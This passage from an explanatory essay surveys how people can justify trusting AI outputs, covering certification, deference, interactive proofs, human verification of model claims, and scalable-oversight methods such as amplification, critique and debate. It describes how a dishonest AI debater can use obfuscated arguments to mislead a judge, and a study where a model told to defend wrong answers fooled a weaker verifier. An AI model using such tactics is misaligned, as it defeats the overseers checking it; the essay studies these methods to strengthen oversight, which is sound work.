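Another objection is that a person can use a reliable system without any reason to think it reliable. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) discusses a robot from the KIARA project that can recognise objects, open doors and map radiation. It helps emergency workers deal with hazards such as dirty bombs, which are explosives that spread radioactive material. Hundreds of developers may have contributed to its software, and a police officer who uses it does not know how good their work was.

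Suppose the robot is very reliable, but the officer doesn't know this. Her belief in its radiation map may still be justified on Goldman's theory. But she would have formed the same belief from a faulty robot that looked identical. She also could not defend her decision to enter a room by citing a success rate she didn't know.

Durán and Formanek's requirement to give reasons answers part of this objection. But Schmidt and Blatt point out that most users lack the knowledge to assess the technical evidence. They propose relying on certifiers, independent institutions that test systems against recognised standards and whose work other experts scrutinise. The officer would then trust the robot because it is certified.

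This brings back some transparency. Developers would need to give certifiers a "construction model" that lists the main components and design choices, the problems they expect and what they have done about them. The certifiers would also be accountable for their assessment, which partly meets Koskinen's demand for someone who can answer for a system. But they could score only systems whose results someone can confirm, such as the radiation map, which they can check with other instruments.

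### The people using the system and the cost of errors

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that reliability should belong to the person and the system together. If the robot's screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced user may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits takes another look. The radiation map can also mislead people because it shows only radiation from solid objects. An officer who doesn't know this might think a room with a radioactive spill is safe.

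There is some evidence that people who use an accurate system do not always become as accurate as the system itself. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on a test of diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Durán accepts that the process whose reliability matters includes the setting in which people use an algorithm. The natural reply is therefore to test people and systems together, as the Swedish trial did. A good result from such a test with experienced radiologists may not apply to beginners.

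Schmidt and Blatt conclude that a process needs a higher rate of true beliefs to count as reliable when an error would have worse consequences. In a well-known example they use, you go to the bank on Friday to make a deposit, see a long queue and decide to come back on Saturday, because you remember that the bank is open then. This seems reasonable if a late deposit would cost you a small fine. If it would be disastrous, you should check the opening hours first, and some philosophers would say that you don't yet *know* the bank will be open.

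Other philosophers would reply that your evidence is the same in both cases, and that the stakes affect only what you should do. On either view, someone deciding whether to rely on an AI system needs stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

The kind of mistake also matters. In the Swedish figures, about 8 in every 1,000 women in the AI group had a cancer that screening found or that appeared in the next two years. A system that marked every scan "no cancer" would have been wrong only about those women, whereas AI-supported screening was wrong about nearly 17 in 1,000, mostly because of false alarms. If reliability meant only a high proportion of correct results, the system that never reported cancer would be more reliable. Screening is better because missing a cancer is much worse than calling a healthy woman back for tests, and this is a judgement about values as well as frequencies.

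Humphreys has made a related objection about very rare but very serious errors. Durán's example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch because its guidance software converted a number to a format too small to hold it. The faulty module had worked on the earlier Ariane 4, so nobody could have foreseen the failure from its good record.

Durán replies that such an error should lead people to look for an indicator of reliability that was missing or unsuitable, such as a check that the old software would work on the new rocket. He would excuse a random fault, and suggests rerunning the program to see whether the error recurs. This test helps little with a network that always gives the same output for the same input, since all of its ordinary mistakes will recur. Durán argues more convincingly that serious errors are a problem for every theory of justification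 and that nobody can demand absolute certainty. People can still limit the harm from a single error, for example by having a radiologist read every scan.

### When to defer to an AI system

Even if a system is more reliable than its user, that does not mean she should always accept its answer. Lange (2025) begins *Epistemic Deference to AI* with what he calls AI preemptionism, the view that when a system is a recognised authority on a question, the user should replace her own reasons with its verdict.

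The argument for preemptionism is based on track records. Suppose a system answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a doctor answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 questions they will disagree about 23 times, and the system will be right in about 19 of those cases. If the doctor overrules it in half the disagreements, chosen at random, the accuracy of the final answers falls from 95% to 87.5%. Overruling the system helps only if she can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

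Lange thinks she sometimes can, and makes three objections to preemptionism. First, a system's output may not take into account everything the user knows, but its record of success may lead her to assume that it does. Second, people who get most of their information through AI systems may struggle to notice when those systems mislead them, because the systems don't show hesitation or self-doubt as a human expert might. Third, a doctor who discards her own reasons in favor of an unexplained verdict ends up not understanding the diagnosis.

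Lange proposes that users should treat an AI system's output as a strong reason to be weighed along with their own. They should defer to a recognised authority by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference if:

- the question falls outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees;
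- the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

For example, a radiologist might know that a patient recently had surgery in an area the system has marked as suspicious. If the system was given only the image, she has a good reason to reconsider its finding.

In ordinary cases, Lange's account is closer to preemptionism than his description suggests. If none of the four conditions applies, the user simply defers. The main difference is that she must watch for exceptions, which requires her to keep using her own judgement. Lange hopes this will keep experts from losing their skills. Sánchez cites one study in which doctors' detection of adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in colonoscopies without AI after they began using AI routinely. The study compared results before and after, so something other than AI may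 have caused the decline.

Lange thinks few current systems meet the requirements for justified deference. Medical imaging systems come close when they have a narrow task, rigorous clinical validation and doctors who can question unusual results. Users of general-purpose chatbots are in a weaker position because they often don't know whether anyone has validated the chatbot on questions like theirs.

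## The view that people can check answers they could not produce

On this view, people can have good reason to accept answers they could never have found, because checking an answer sometimes takes much less effort or skill than finding it. This difference is called verification asymmetry. Someone who can check an answer does not need to decide whether to defer to the system that gave it, so she needs neither a record of the system's past results nor evidence that anyone has validated it on questions like hers.

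### Factors and timetables

It is easier to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 than to find the two factors given only 8,051, and the difference grows with the size of the numbers. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by the school method takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer finishes in a tiny fraction of a second. Finding those primes from their 600-digit product by trying divisors one by one could take around 10³⁰⁰ attempts. Much faster methods exist, but no publicly known one would let present-day computers factor such a product.

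RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. On 2 December 2026, US security agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, although experts cited in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) said that RSA was unaffected. A fast way of factoring would break RSA, but people could check the factors as easily as before, because checking doesn't depend on the answer being hard to find.

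Exam timetables can also be easier to check than to produce. A university that has to fit 40 exams into ten time slots has 10⁴⁰ ways of doing it, most of which would give some student two exams at the same time. A clerk can check a proposed timetable without knowing how a person or machine came up with it, by going through at most 780 pairs of exams to see whether any two in the same slot have a student in common.

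AI systems have already produced mathematics that people can check but had not managed to produce themselves. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, possible exceptions to a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, do not exist. Number theorists had failed to settle the question for decades. The proof was eight pages long, and mathematicians soon shortened it to five, which an expert can check in a few hours, according to *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

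### The class NP

Complexity theorists, who study how hard computational problems are, make the idea precise by measuring how the number of steps in a computation grows with the size of the problem. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n³. When n is 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

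The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a certificate, meaning evidence of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. If the answer is "no", nothing passes the check. "Can these exams fit into ten slots without a clash?" is in NP because a timetable without clashes is a certificate. "Does this statement have a formal proof of at most a million lines?" is also in NP, because a program such as Lean can check the proof.

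Whether P equals NP is an open problem. If the two classes were equal, every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe the classes differ, as Basu and Sabin (2026) note in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, but nobody had published a proof by late November 2026.

AI systems had by then settled some questions related to P versus NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The two companies had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that one central problem in NP takes exponential time to solve. That refutation lowered Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and the VP ≠ VNP proofs then raised it to 96%.

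The view that people can check answers they could not produce does not depend on whether P equals NP. If P equalled NP, the same certificates would exist and people could check them just as easily. People might also find some of them without help, although Basu and Sabin point out that a proof of P = NP would not necessarily supply a method fast enough to use.

A more serious limitation is that NP guarantees short certificates only for "yes" answers. If an AI system reports that the 40 exams cannot fit into ten slots, the clerk has no timetable to inspect. The system could list all 10⁴⁰ arrangements and point out a clash in each, but the list would be too long for her to read. Sometimes there is a short proof, for example when one student is taking eleven of the exams, but nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would work in every case.

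### Questioning an untrusted prover

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. In these proofs, a verifier with limited time questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be lying, and can in this way check answers it could not produce itself.

In a familiar illustration, a colour-blind woman has two balls that look the same to her, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green. She hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks him whether she swapped them. He can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same he can only guess, and he will be right half the time. His chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so if he gets 20 rounds right, she has excellent evidence for a difference that she cannot see.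 The test works only if he doesn't know how the coin landed, because otherwise he could answer correctly even if the balls were the same colour.

Such a procedure is complete if true claims usually pass when the prover follows the rules, and sound if false claims rarely pass whatever the prover does. A useful procedure needs both properties, since a verifier could achieve completeness by accepting every claim or soundness by rejecting every claim. The usual definition requires the verifier to accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3 and a false one with probability at most 1/3. Repeating the procedure enough times and taking the majority verdict makes both kinds of error as rare as desired.

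IP is the class of questions that have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP, claims that no timetable exists, and many questions about games, such as whether the first player can force a win within a set number of moves. An ordinary certificate for a forced win might have to contain a reply to every possible defence, but Shamir's theorem shows that a verifier can become almost certain of the answer by asking a manageable number of questions.

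The main technique, the sum-check protocol, turns the claim into one about an enormous sum and then shrinks that sum. For a small example, let g(x, y) = x + 2xy. Its values when x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 4, but suppose the prover claims the total is 6.

1. The verifier asks for a formula in x alone that gives the sum over the two values of y. The correct formula is 4x.
2. The verifier tests whether the formula's values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 6. The correct formula would fail, so the prover has to send a wrong one, such as 6x.
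3. The verifier picks a random number, say x = 37. The prover must now defend 6 × 37 = 222 as the sum of g(37, 0) and g(37, 1), which is really 148.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random x will almost certainly leave the prover with another false claim to defend. Each round removes one variable, until only one value of g is left, which the verifier can compute herself. With 100 variables, the original sum has about 10³⁰ terms, but the protocol takes only 100 rounds.

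The theorem is less useful for checking an AI system's answers in practice. An honest prover may need far more computing power than any real machine has. The verifier is an algorithm that makes no mistakes, whereas a person can make mistakes, and a polynomial number of steps can still be too many for a person to carry out.

### Checking a matrix product

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a more practical example in 1977. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two n × n matrices A and B by the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications, or a billion when n = 1,000. Suppose an AI system supplies a matrix C as its answer for AB.

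The verifier writes down a random list t of n zeros and ones. She multiplies B by t, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times t. If AB = C, the two lists match. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes only n² multiplications, and each check does this three times, so one check takes about 3 million multiplications and 20 checks take about 60 million.

A false product passes one check at most half the time. Suppose C is wrong in row j and column k. Changing the kth number in t from 0 to 1 changes the jth entry of the difference between the two lists by the size of the error. That entry can be zero for one of the two values but not for both. For instance, take

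A = (1 2 ; 3 4), B = (5 6 ; 7 8), AB = (19 22 ; 43 50),

where a semicolon separates the rows, and suppose that C has 51 in place of 50. With t = (0, 1) the verifier gets (22, 50) from A and B but (22, 51) from C, and rejects. With t = (1, 0) both sides give (19, 43) and the error escapes. Two of the four possible lists expose it. If she draws a new list each time, a false product passes all 20 checks with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

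The comparison with a billion slightly overstates the advantage of checking, because there are faster ways to multiply matrices. Aaronson reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that on 24 November 2026 OpenAI proved that the number of steps in the best possible method grows roughly as n to the power 9/4. Many experts had expected the exponent to be 2, which would have made finding a product hardly slower than checking it for large matrices. Finding a product is therefore provably harder than checking one with Freivalds's method, whereas the corresponding gap for NP is still a conjecture. But the gap is modest, since the two growth rates differ by a factor of n to the power 1/4, which is less than 6 when n is 1,000.

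### When the verifier makes mistakes

People misread numbers and get tired, so *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces the flawless algorithm that verifies an interactive proof with a human who makes mistakes. The paper still assumes that the prover, a language model, has unlimited computing power, but allows that even an honest model may fail to answer a question adequately.

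In their example, a conference organiser reviews a schedule that a model presents as free of conflicts. She notices that Lee appears as both keynote speaker and panellist, and asks whether Lee can attend both sessions. The model has to show her where both sessions are listed. If the panel starts at 10:15 and the keynote does not finish until 10:30, she has found a conflict and rejects the schedule. She does not need to know how the model drew up the schedule or whether its explanation is faithful.

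The schedule stays fixed during the review, and she can do only a limited number of rounds. In each round she chooses a check, the model supplies the details, and she carries it out. She rejects the schedule if a check fails or if she runs out of rounds. A round spent only on clarification doesn't count towards acceptance.

Passed checks add to a running evidence value, which starts at 1. Two numbers determine how much each check adds:

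- q, the highest probability that a false claim passes the check when the person does it correctly;
- c, the lowest probability that she does it correctly.

Zhang and colleagues assume the worst, that a false claim always passes when she makes a mistake. The probability that it passes is then at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q),

and each pass multiplies the evidence by 1/q̄. For Freivalds's check q is 1/2, so if c is 0.99, q̄ is 0.505 and a pass almost doubles the evidence. Someone who is willing to accept at most 5% of false claims stops and accepts when the evidence reaches 20. Four passes bring it to about 15 and five to about 30, so she needs five.

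The checker accepts any given false claim with a probability of at most 5%, however cleverly the model adapts its answers. The reasoning is similar to that for a gambler who starts with £1 in a game that is fair or tilted against her, where her stake roughly doubles if she wins and vanishes if she loses. Her chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20. The proof does not require the rounds to be independent or the model to be honest.

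The guarantee for true claims depends on the model answering questions adequately. If a is the lowest probability that it does so for any question, a true claim survives each round with probability at least a × c, and multiplying this bound over all the rounds needed gives the bound for the whole review. When a and c are both 0.99, a true claim has at least a 90% chance of surviving five rounds, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 67% for 20 rounds.

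Additional checks therefore make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give the model or the person more chances to make a mistake that gets a true claim rejected. If the person has a fixed amount of attention, a longer review also leaves less for each check. Zhang and colleagues consider a review of 20 × 20 matrices in which the verifier should accept at most 5% of false products and reject at most 10% of true ones. Under their assumptions, only a review of exactly five checks meets both targets. Multiplying the matrices in full would be an exact test, but they assume the verifier would get it wrong about 6% of the time, so it misses the target for false products. The five checks lose this advantage if the full multiplication is half as demanding as they assume.

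Spot checks work much less well on the schedule. Ten sessions generate 100 requirements about rooms and speakers, and a bad schedule may violate only one of them, which a random draw would pick once in 100 times. If the organiser does each check correctly 90% of the time, she needs 332 checks to cut the chance of missing the fault to one in 20, and a good schedule would have almost no chance of passing them all. She would do better to go through all 100 requirements once. Freivalds's method needs so few checks because a single wrong entry affects the result for at least half of all possible lists. A theorem from the early 1990s shows that a computer can rewrite any NP certificate to have a similar property, so that a verifier who reads a few randomly chosen symbols will usually notice if the certificate is false. But the rewritten certificate is meant for a program, and a person would find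 it harder to follow than the original.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a second language model, instead of a person, acted as the verifier. On 198 difficult science questions, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Sonnet 4.6, and the answers it accepted without revision were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. On 513 harder questions, it accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers but only 25% of the right ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence of a wrong answer to the science questions, Haiku accepted it in 9% of cases. These simulations do not test the theorems, because Haiku was not following prescribed checks or counting evidence.

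Nobody has measured c for real reviewers. An average success rate would not be enough, because the guarantees need a value that holds even when a model answers accurately but lays out the records in a way that makes them easy to misread. Until someone justifies such a value for a particular task, the 5% depends on a guess about the reviewer.

### Claims without short certificates or exact specifications

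Some true claims have no support short enough to check. Shamir's theorem also implies that questions outside PSPACE have no interactive proof with a single prover and a polynomial-time verifier. For formal proofs, no rule can calculate, from the length of any provable statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof. If there were such a rule, a computer could decide whether a statement was provable by trying every proof up to that length, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can decide this in general. As a result, even the shortest proofs of some short statements are far too long for any person or machine to go through.

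Other claims lack a specification, an exact statement of what the answer must satisfy. "No student has two exams at once" is exact, but "This timetable is fair to students who work in the evenings" can't be checked until somebody decides what would count as unfair. Zhang and colleagues limit their guarantees to statements that are definitely true or false, and exclude creative work and contested judgements. Even an exact specification may leave out something people care about, and the check will then pass answers they would reject. People disagree about how many of the tasks given to AI systems can have a useful specification.

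### A theorem on accuracy, trust and reasoning

A different kind of limit concerns systems that people trust without checking each answer. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all of these properties:

- **Accuracy.** The system never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know".
- **Trust.** Some group of people assume that the system is accurate.
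- **Human-level reasoning.** Whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

The proof adapts arguments by Kurt Gödel and Turing. Suppose that system A judges whether computer programs eventually stop. In the simplest case, A always gives a verdict, and it is always the same for the same program. Someone writes a program G that submits its own code to A. G then runs forever if A's verdict is that G stops, and stops at once if A gives any other verdict.

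If A answered that G stops, the answer would be wrong, so an accurate A never gives it. G therefore stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow this short argument to prove that G stops. Since people can solve a problem that A can't, A lacks human-level reasoning in the sense defined. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result with a time limit, so the conflict does not depend on programs that run forever.

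The theorem is less damaging than it sounds because G is a problem built to defeat one particular system, A. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that A could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Developers could also extend A to handle G, although someone could then write a new program to defeat the extended version.

The theorem also does not show that trust in an AI system is never warranted, because "trust" here means only the assumption that the system never errs, whatever the reasons for that assumption. Someone who thinks that a system is right 99.9% of the time does not trust it in this sense. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to systems that give probabilities within 0.25 of the true ones. For any such system that always finishes, there is a program, again built specifically for that system, that stops with probability at least 0.99 but on which the system always abstains.

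A second AI system that assumed A's accuracy could give the same proof about G, so the proof does not show that human minds can do something machines cannot. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued from Gödel's work that human minds can, but Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their own result from that conclusion. People can also be in A's position. If someone asks a scrupulously accurate woman, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", both "yes" and "no" would be wrong, so she has to decline. Her friends, who trust her never to say anything false, can work out that the correct answer is "no".

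The proof about G depends on the assumption that A is accurate. If A is inaccurate, it may report that G stops, and G will then run forever while the people who trusted A believe they have proved that it stops. The theorem is therefore relevant mainly to people who accept everything a system tells them. A verifier in an interactive proof does not assume that the prover is accurate, and accepts a claim only because it has passed the verifier's checks.

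## The view that AI systems can help people judge other AI systems

A person may be unable to check an AI system's answer because the argument for it is too long or uses knowledge she lacks. On this view, she can still have good reason to accept the answer if other AI systems break the question into smaller ones that she can judge. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term "scalable oversight" for methods that turn hard problems into easier ones where people's judgement is reliable. The person who decides is called the judge, though a weaker AI model can take her place.

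The AI helpers may be mistaken or dishonest, so theorists look for arrangements in which the judge does not have to trust them, just as the verifier in an interactive proof does not have to trust the prover.

### Splitting a question into parts

Suppose a city council wants to know whether a model's plan for a new bus network would shorten most people's journeys. Officials can't answer this directly, but they can ask how many people travel between each pair of districts, how long those journeys take now, and how long they would take under the plan. An AI system answers these questions, or splits them again if they are still too hard. Eventually the questions are small enough for a person to check the answers, such as how long one bus takes between two stops.

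*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) calls this "factored cognition". Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a version called amplification, which uses the splitting to train a model:

1. A person splits a question into subquestions.
2. The current model answers them.
3. The person combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
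4. Training teaches the model to give that answer directly, so that it can help with harder questions in the next round.

The method depends on someone asking the right subquestions. If nobody asks whether the new buses fit under the city's bridges, none of the answers will reveal that they don't. The number of subquestions also grows quickly. Splitting each question into ten produces 100,000 subquestions after five levels, and people could check only a few.

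### AI-written criticism

A second AI system, the critic, can look for the weak point instead. It names a specific fault in the first system's answer, and the judge checks whether the fault is real. A critic might report that one route in the bus plan passes under a bridge too low for double-deckers. An official can look up the bridge's height, even if she would never have noticed the problem in a 200-page plan.

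A confirmed fault is a good reason to reject an answer, but an AI critic's failure to find one is a weaker reason to accept it, because the critic may have missed something. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites research in which AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes described problems that did not exist. It also cites a finding that larger models are better critics but produce work that is harder to criticise, so it is unclear whether criticism will keep up as models improve.

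If the judge cannot tell whether a fault is real, another system can criticise the criticism, and a third can criticise that. Irving and colleagues describe debate as the natural limit of this process.

### The rules of debate

In the game they propose, two AI systems, here called Alice and Bob, compete to convince a human judge:

1. Both receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
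3. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. One wins and the other loses, so they gain nothing by cooperating.

Neither debater has to defend an assigned answer, and both may give the same one. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the debaters are asked where to go on holiday, and Alice suggests Alaska while Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to decide only whether the passport can arrive in time, not compare everything about the two places. A full comparison would involve many lines of argument, but the debate follows only one, because each debater chooses the strongest reply available.

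The debate proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. If it is, a system trained to win debates should learn to answer honestly, and people could then use its answers without holding a debate each time.

### A disagreement about 1,024 steps

Suppose a calculation starts at 0 and applies one rule 1,024 times: multiply by 21, add 7, and keep only the last four digits. The first three results are 7, 154 and 3,241. Alice says the final number is 5,618, and Bob says it is 9,008. The judge is willing to check only one step.

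Alice must first state the number after step 512. If Bob agrees with it, the error must be in the second half. If he disagrees, there must be an error in the first half. Alice then states the number at the middle of the disputed half, and they continue in the same way. If her only mistake is at step 701, the debate goes as follows.

| Round | Alice gives the number after step | Bob's response | Steps still in dispute |
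|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | agrees | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | disagrees | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | agrees | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | disagrees | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | agrees | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | agrees | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | agrees | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | agrees | 701–704 |
| 9 | 702 | disagrees | 701–702 |
| 10 | 701 | disagrees | 701 |

Alice and Bob agree that the number after step 700 was 5,900. Alice says step 701 changed it to 3,917. The judge calculates that 21 × 5,900 + 7 = 123,907, which leaves 3,907, so Alice loses. If Alice had been right throughout, Bob would have ended at a correct step whichever part he disputed.

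Doubling the length of the calculation adds one round, so a calculation with 10³⁰ steps needs about 100 rounds. Irving and colleagues apply the same idea to counting the primes below a large number. Alice states how many primes are in each half of the range, and Bob disputes one of the halves. They keep halving the disputed range until the judge only has to check whether a single number is prime.

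The method requires each step to have only one correct result. If a simulation includes random events, Alice can choose outcomes that are plausible one at a time but almost impossible together. For example, she might report that 1,000 coin tosses all came up heads, and Bob could not point to any single toss as an error. Irving and colleagues leave this problem open.

### What the complexity result assumes

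Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle any question in PSPACE, as can interactive proofs with one prover. A judge working alone can answer questions in P. If one debater can give her a certificate, she can also answer those in NP. If a second debater can reply, she can answer questions of the form "is there a statement x such that the judge accepts x whatever reply y the opponent gives?" If the debaters can alternate for a polynomial number of statements, she can answer any question in PSPACE.

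The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning each debater always finds the best possible statement, however much computation this takes. In the example above, Bob had to know the correct number at every midpoint, or he might have disputed the wrong half. The theorem also assumes that the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm that makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, since real AI systems have limited computing power and people are not flawless algorithms.

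Irving and colleagues worry that people tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe. They also worry that a debate may end on a point the judge does not understand. They imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, which comes down to whether one statement about "functors" follows from three others. A judge might see that it does without knowing what a functor is, but the researchers do not know whether people could do this reliably.

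Under the same ideal conditions, a judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a calculation made up of simple logical operations on zeros and ones. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob points to one he thinks is wrong. The judge reads which operation he chose, its two inputs and Alice's result. For s operations, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 binary digits, or 13 when s is 1,024. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every question debate can settle efficiently, the amount the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. However, a single step may still be hard to judge, even when there is little to read.

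### Obfuscated arguments

The main theoretical objection to debate is that it assumes optimal play. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that when people debated physics questions under rules like these, dishonest debaters could often use "obfuscated arguments". In such an argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false and that some step must therefore be wrong, but neither can find that step.

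Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. Suppose Alice claims it is prime. She argues that, apart from 1 and itself, it has no factor below some number X and none above. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without finding a factor. If he guesses, Alice divides the range he picks in the same way. Bob will almost certainly end up disputing a small range that contains no factors, so Alice's claim about it will be true.

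Barnes and Christiano think that Bob could win this debate by explaining to the judge why factors are so hard to find. They worry more about a general strategy in which a dishonest debater repeatedly adopts subclaims that would support her answer but have only about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After ten independent subclaims of this kind, the chance that all of them are true is about one in 1,000. Her argument then almost certainly contains a false statement, but neither she nor her opponent knows where it is.

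The judge cannot reject every long argument in which no one can find a mistake, because an honest debater may also need a long argument, and a dishonest opponent can insist that it must contain an error somewhere. If a long argument has only one false step, random spot checks would usually miss it.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if a random search would probably expose a false conclusion. The argument must be either short enough to search or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are. This excludes a lot of expert knowledge. From long experience, an engineer may have good reason to be 90% confident that a design will work, but be unable to give an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

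### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob can defeat a false argument without finding its flaw. Alice becomes the prover and Bob the estimator.

1. Alice makes a claim, and Bob estimates the probability that it is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
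4. Alice chooses a subclaim and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that the judge can decide.

Alice gains points if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's errors, and more points for larger errors. She loses points if she gets the direction wrong. In the last round, the score compares Bob's estimate with the judge's verdict. In earlier rounds, it compares his estimate for a claim with what his estimates for its subclaims imply.

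Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. This lets him reject Alice's claim without saying where the error is. If the judge decides the subclaims directly, Alice gains nothing on average by calling one of his estimates too low, because she would gain 0.1 points nine times in ten and lose 0.9 points the other time.

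Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for every dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who wins on average with only moderately more computing power than she has. The computing power Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so Alice may split a claim into only a few at a time.

A dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against a true claim. Suppose the claim depends on 100 true subclaims. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 99% chance of being true. He is wrong by only one percentage point about each subclaim but completely wrong about the claim, so Alice gains very little by correcting any single estimate.

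An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is answered wrongly with probability at most ε, the overall answer is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. An argument that needs all 100 of its subclaims to be correct has a ρ of 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast such arguments with the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If 66 out of 99 studies did, 17 of those 66 would have to be mistaken to reverse the majority, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 did, a single mistake would reverse it, and ρ would be 50.

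The method may reject a true claim if the only argument the prover can find is unstable, but instability does not help false claims pass. The need for stability rules out most long mathematical proofs, in which one false step can ruin the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for the others. In a revision dated July 2026, they corrected their main theorem, which had used the wrong definition of stability. The guarantee still applies only on average over many questions, so a dishonest prover might win on a particular one.

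In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) use simpler rules and obtain a guarantee for each question. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob can either dispute one subclaim or show that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. If she says that 66 of 99 studies support the drug when most of the 99 don't, at least 17 of those 66 subclaims must be false, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a false one by choosing at random. If she says that exactly 50 support it, he might have to examine all 50 to find a false one, so he wins by objecting that her argument is too sensitive. Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does.

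When the subclaims must be split further, through d levels, Bob's chance of reaching a false statement is at least 1/ρᵈ. Reliably catching a false claim therefore takes on the order of ρᵈ debates, each ending with a human judgement. With ρ = 4 and five levels, ρᵈ is 1,024, whereas checking every smallest part of an argument with 99 subclaims per split would take about 9.5 billion judgements. Bob needs many debates because he has to search at random; a debater who could find the flaw would need only one. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it has access only to people's judgements and no information about how they reach them.

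These results largely fit the limit that Barnes and Christiano described. The new methods work for robust arguments, which would have to contain many errors for the conclusion to be wrong. They offer no way to find a single hidden flaw in a long argument where every step matters.

### Systematic errors by the judge

All of these theorems assume that the judge decides the last small question correctly. If her mistakes are random, she can reconsider the question or consult others. Three judges who each make independent mistakes 10% of the time will reach a wrong majority verdict only 2.8% of the time.

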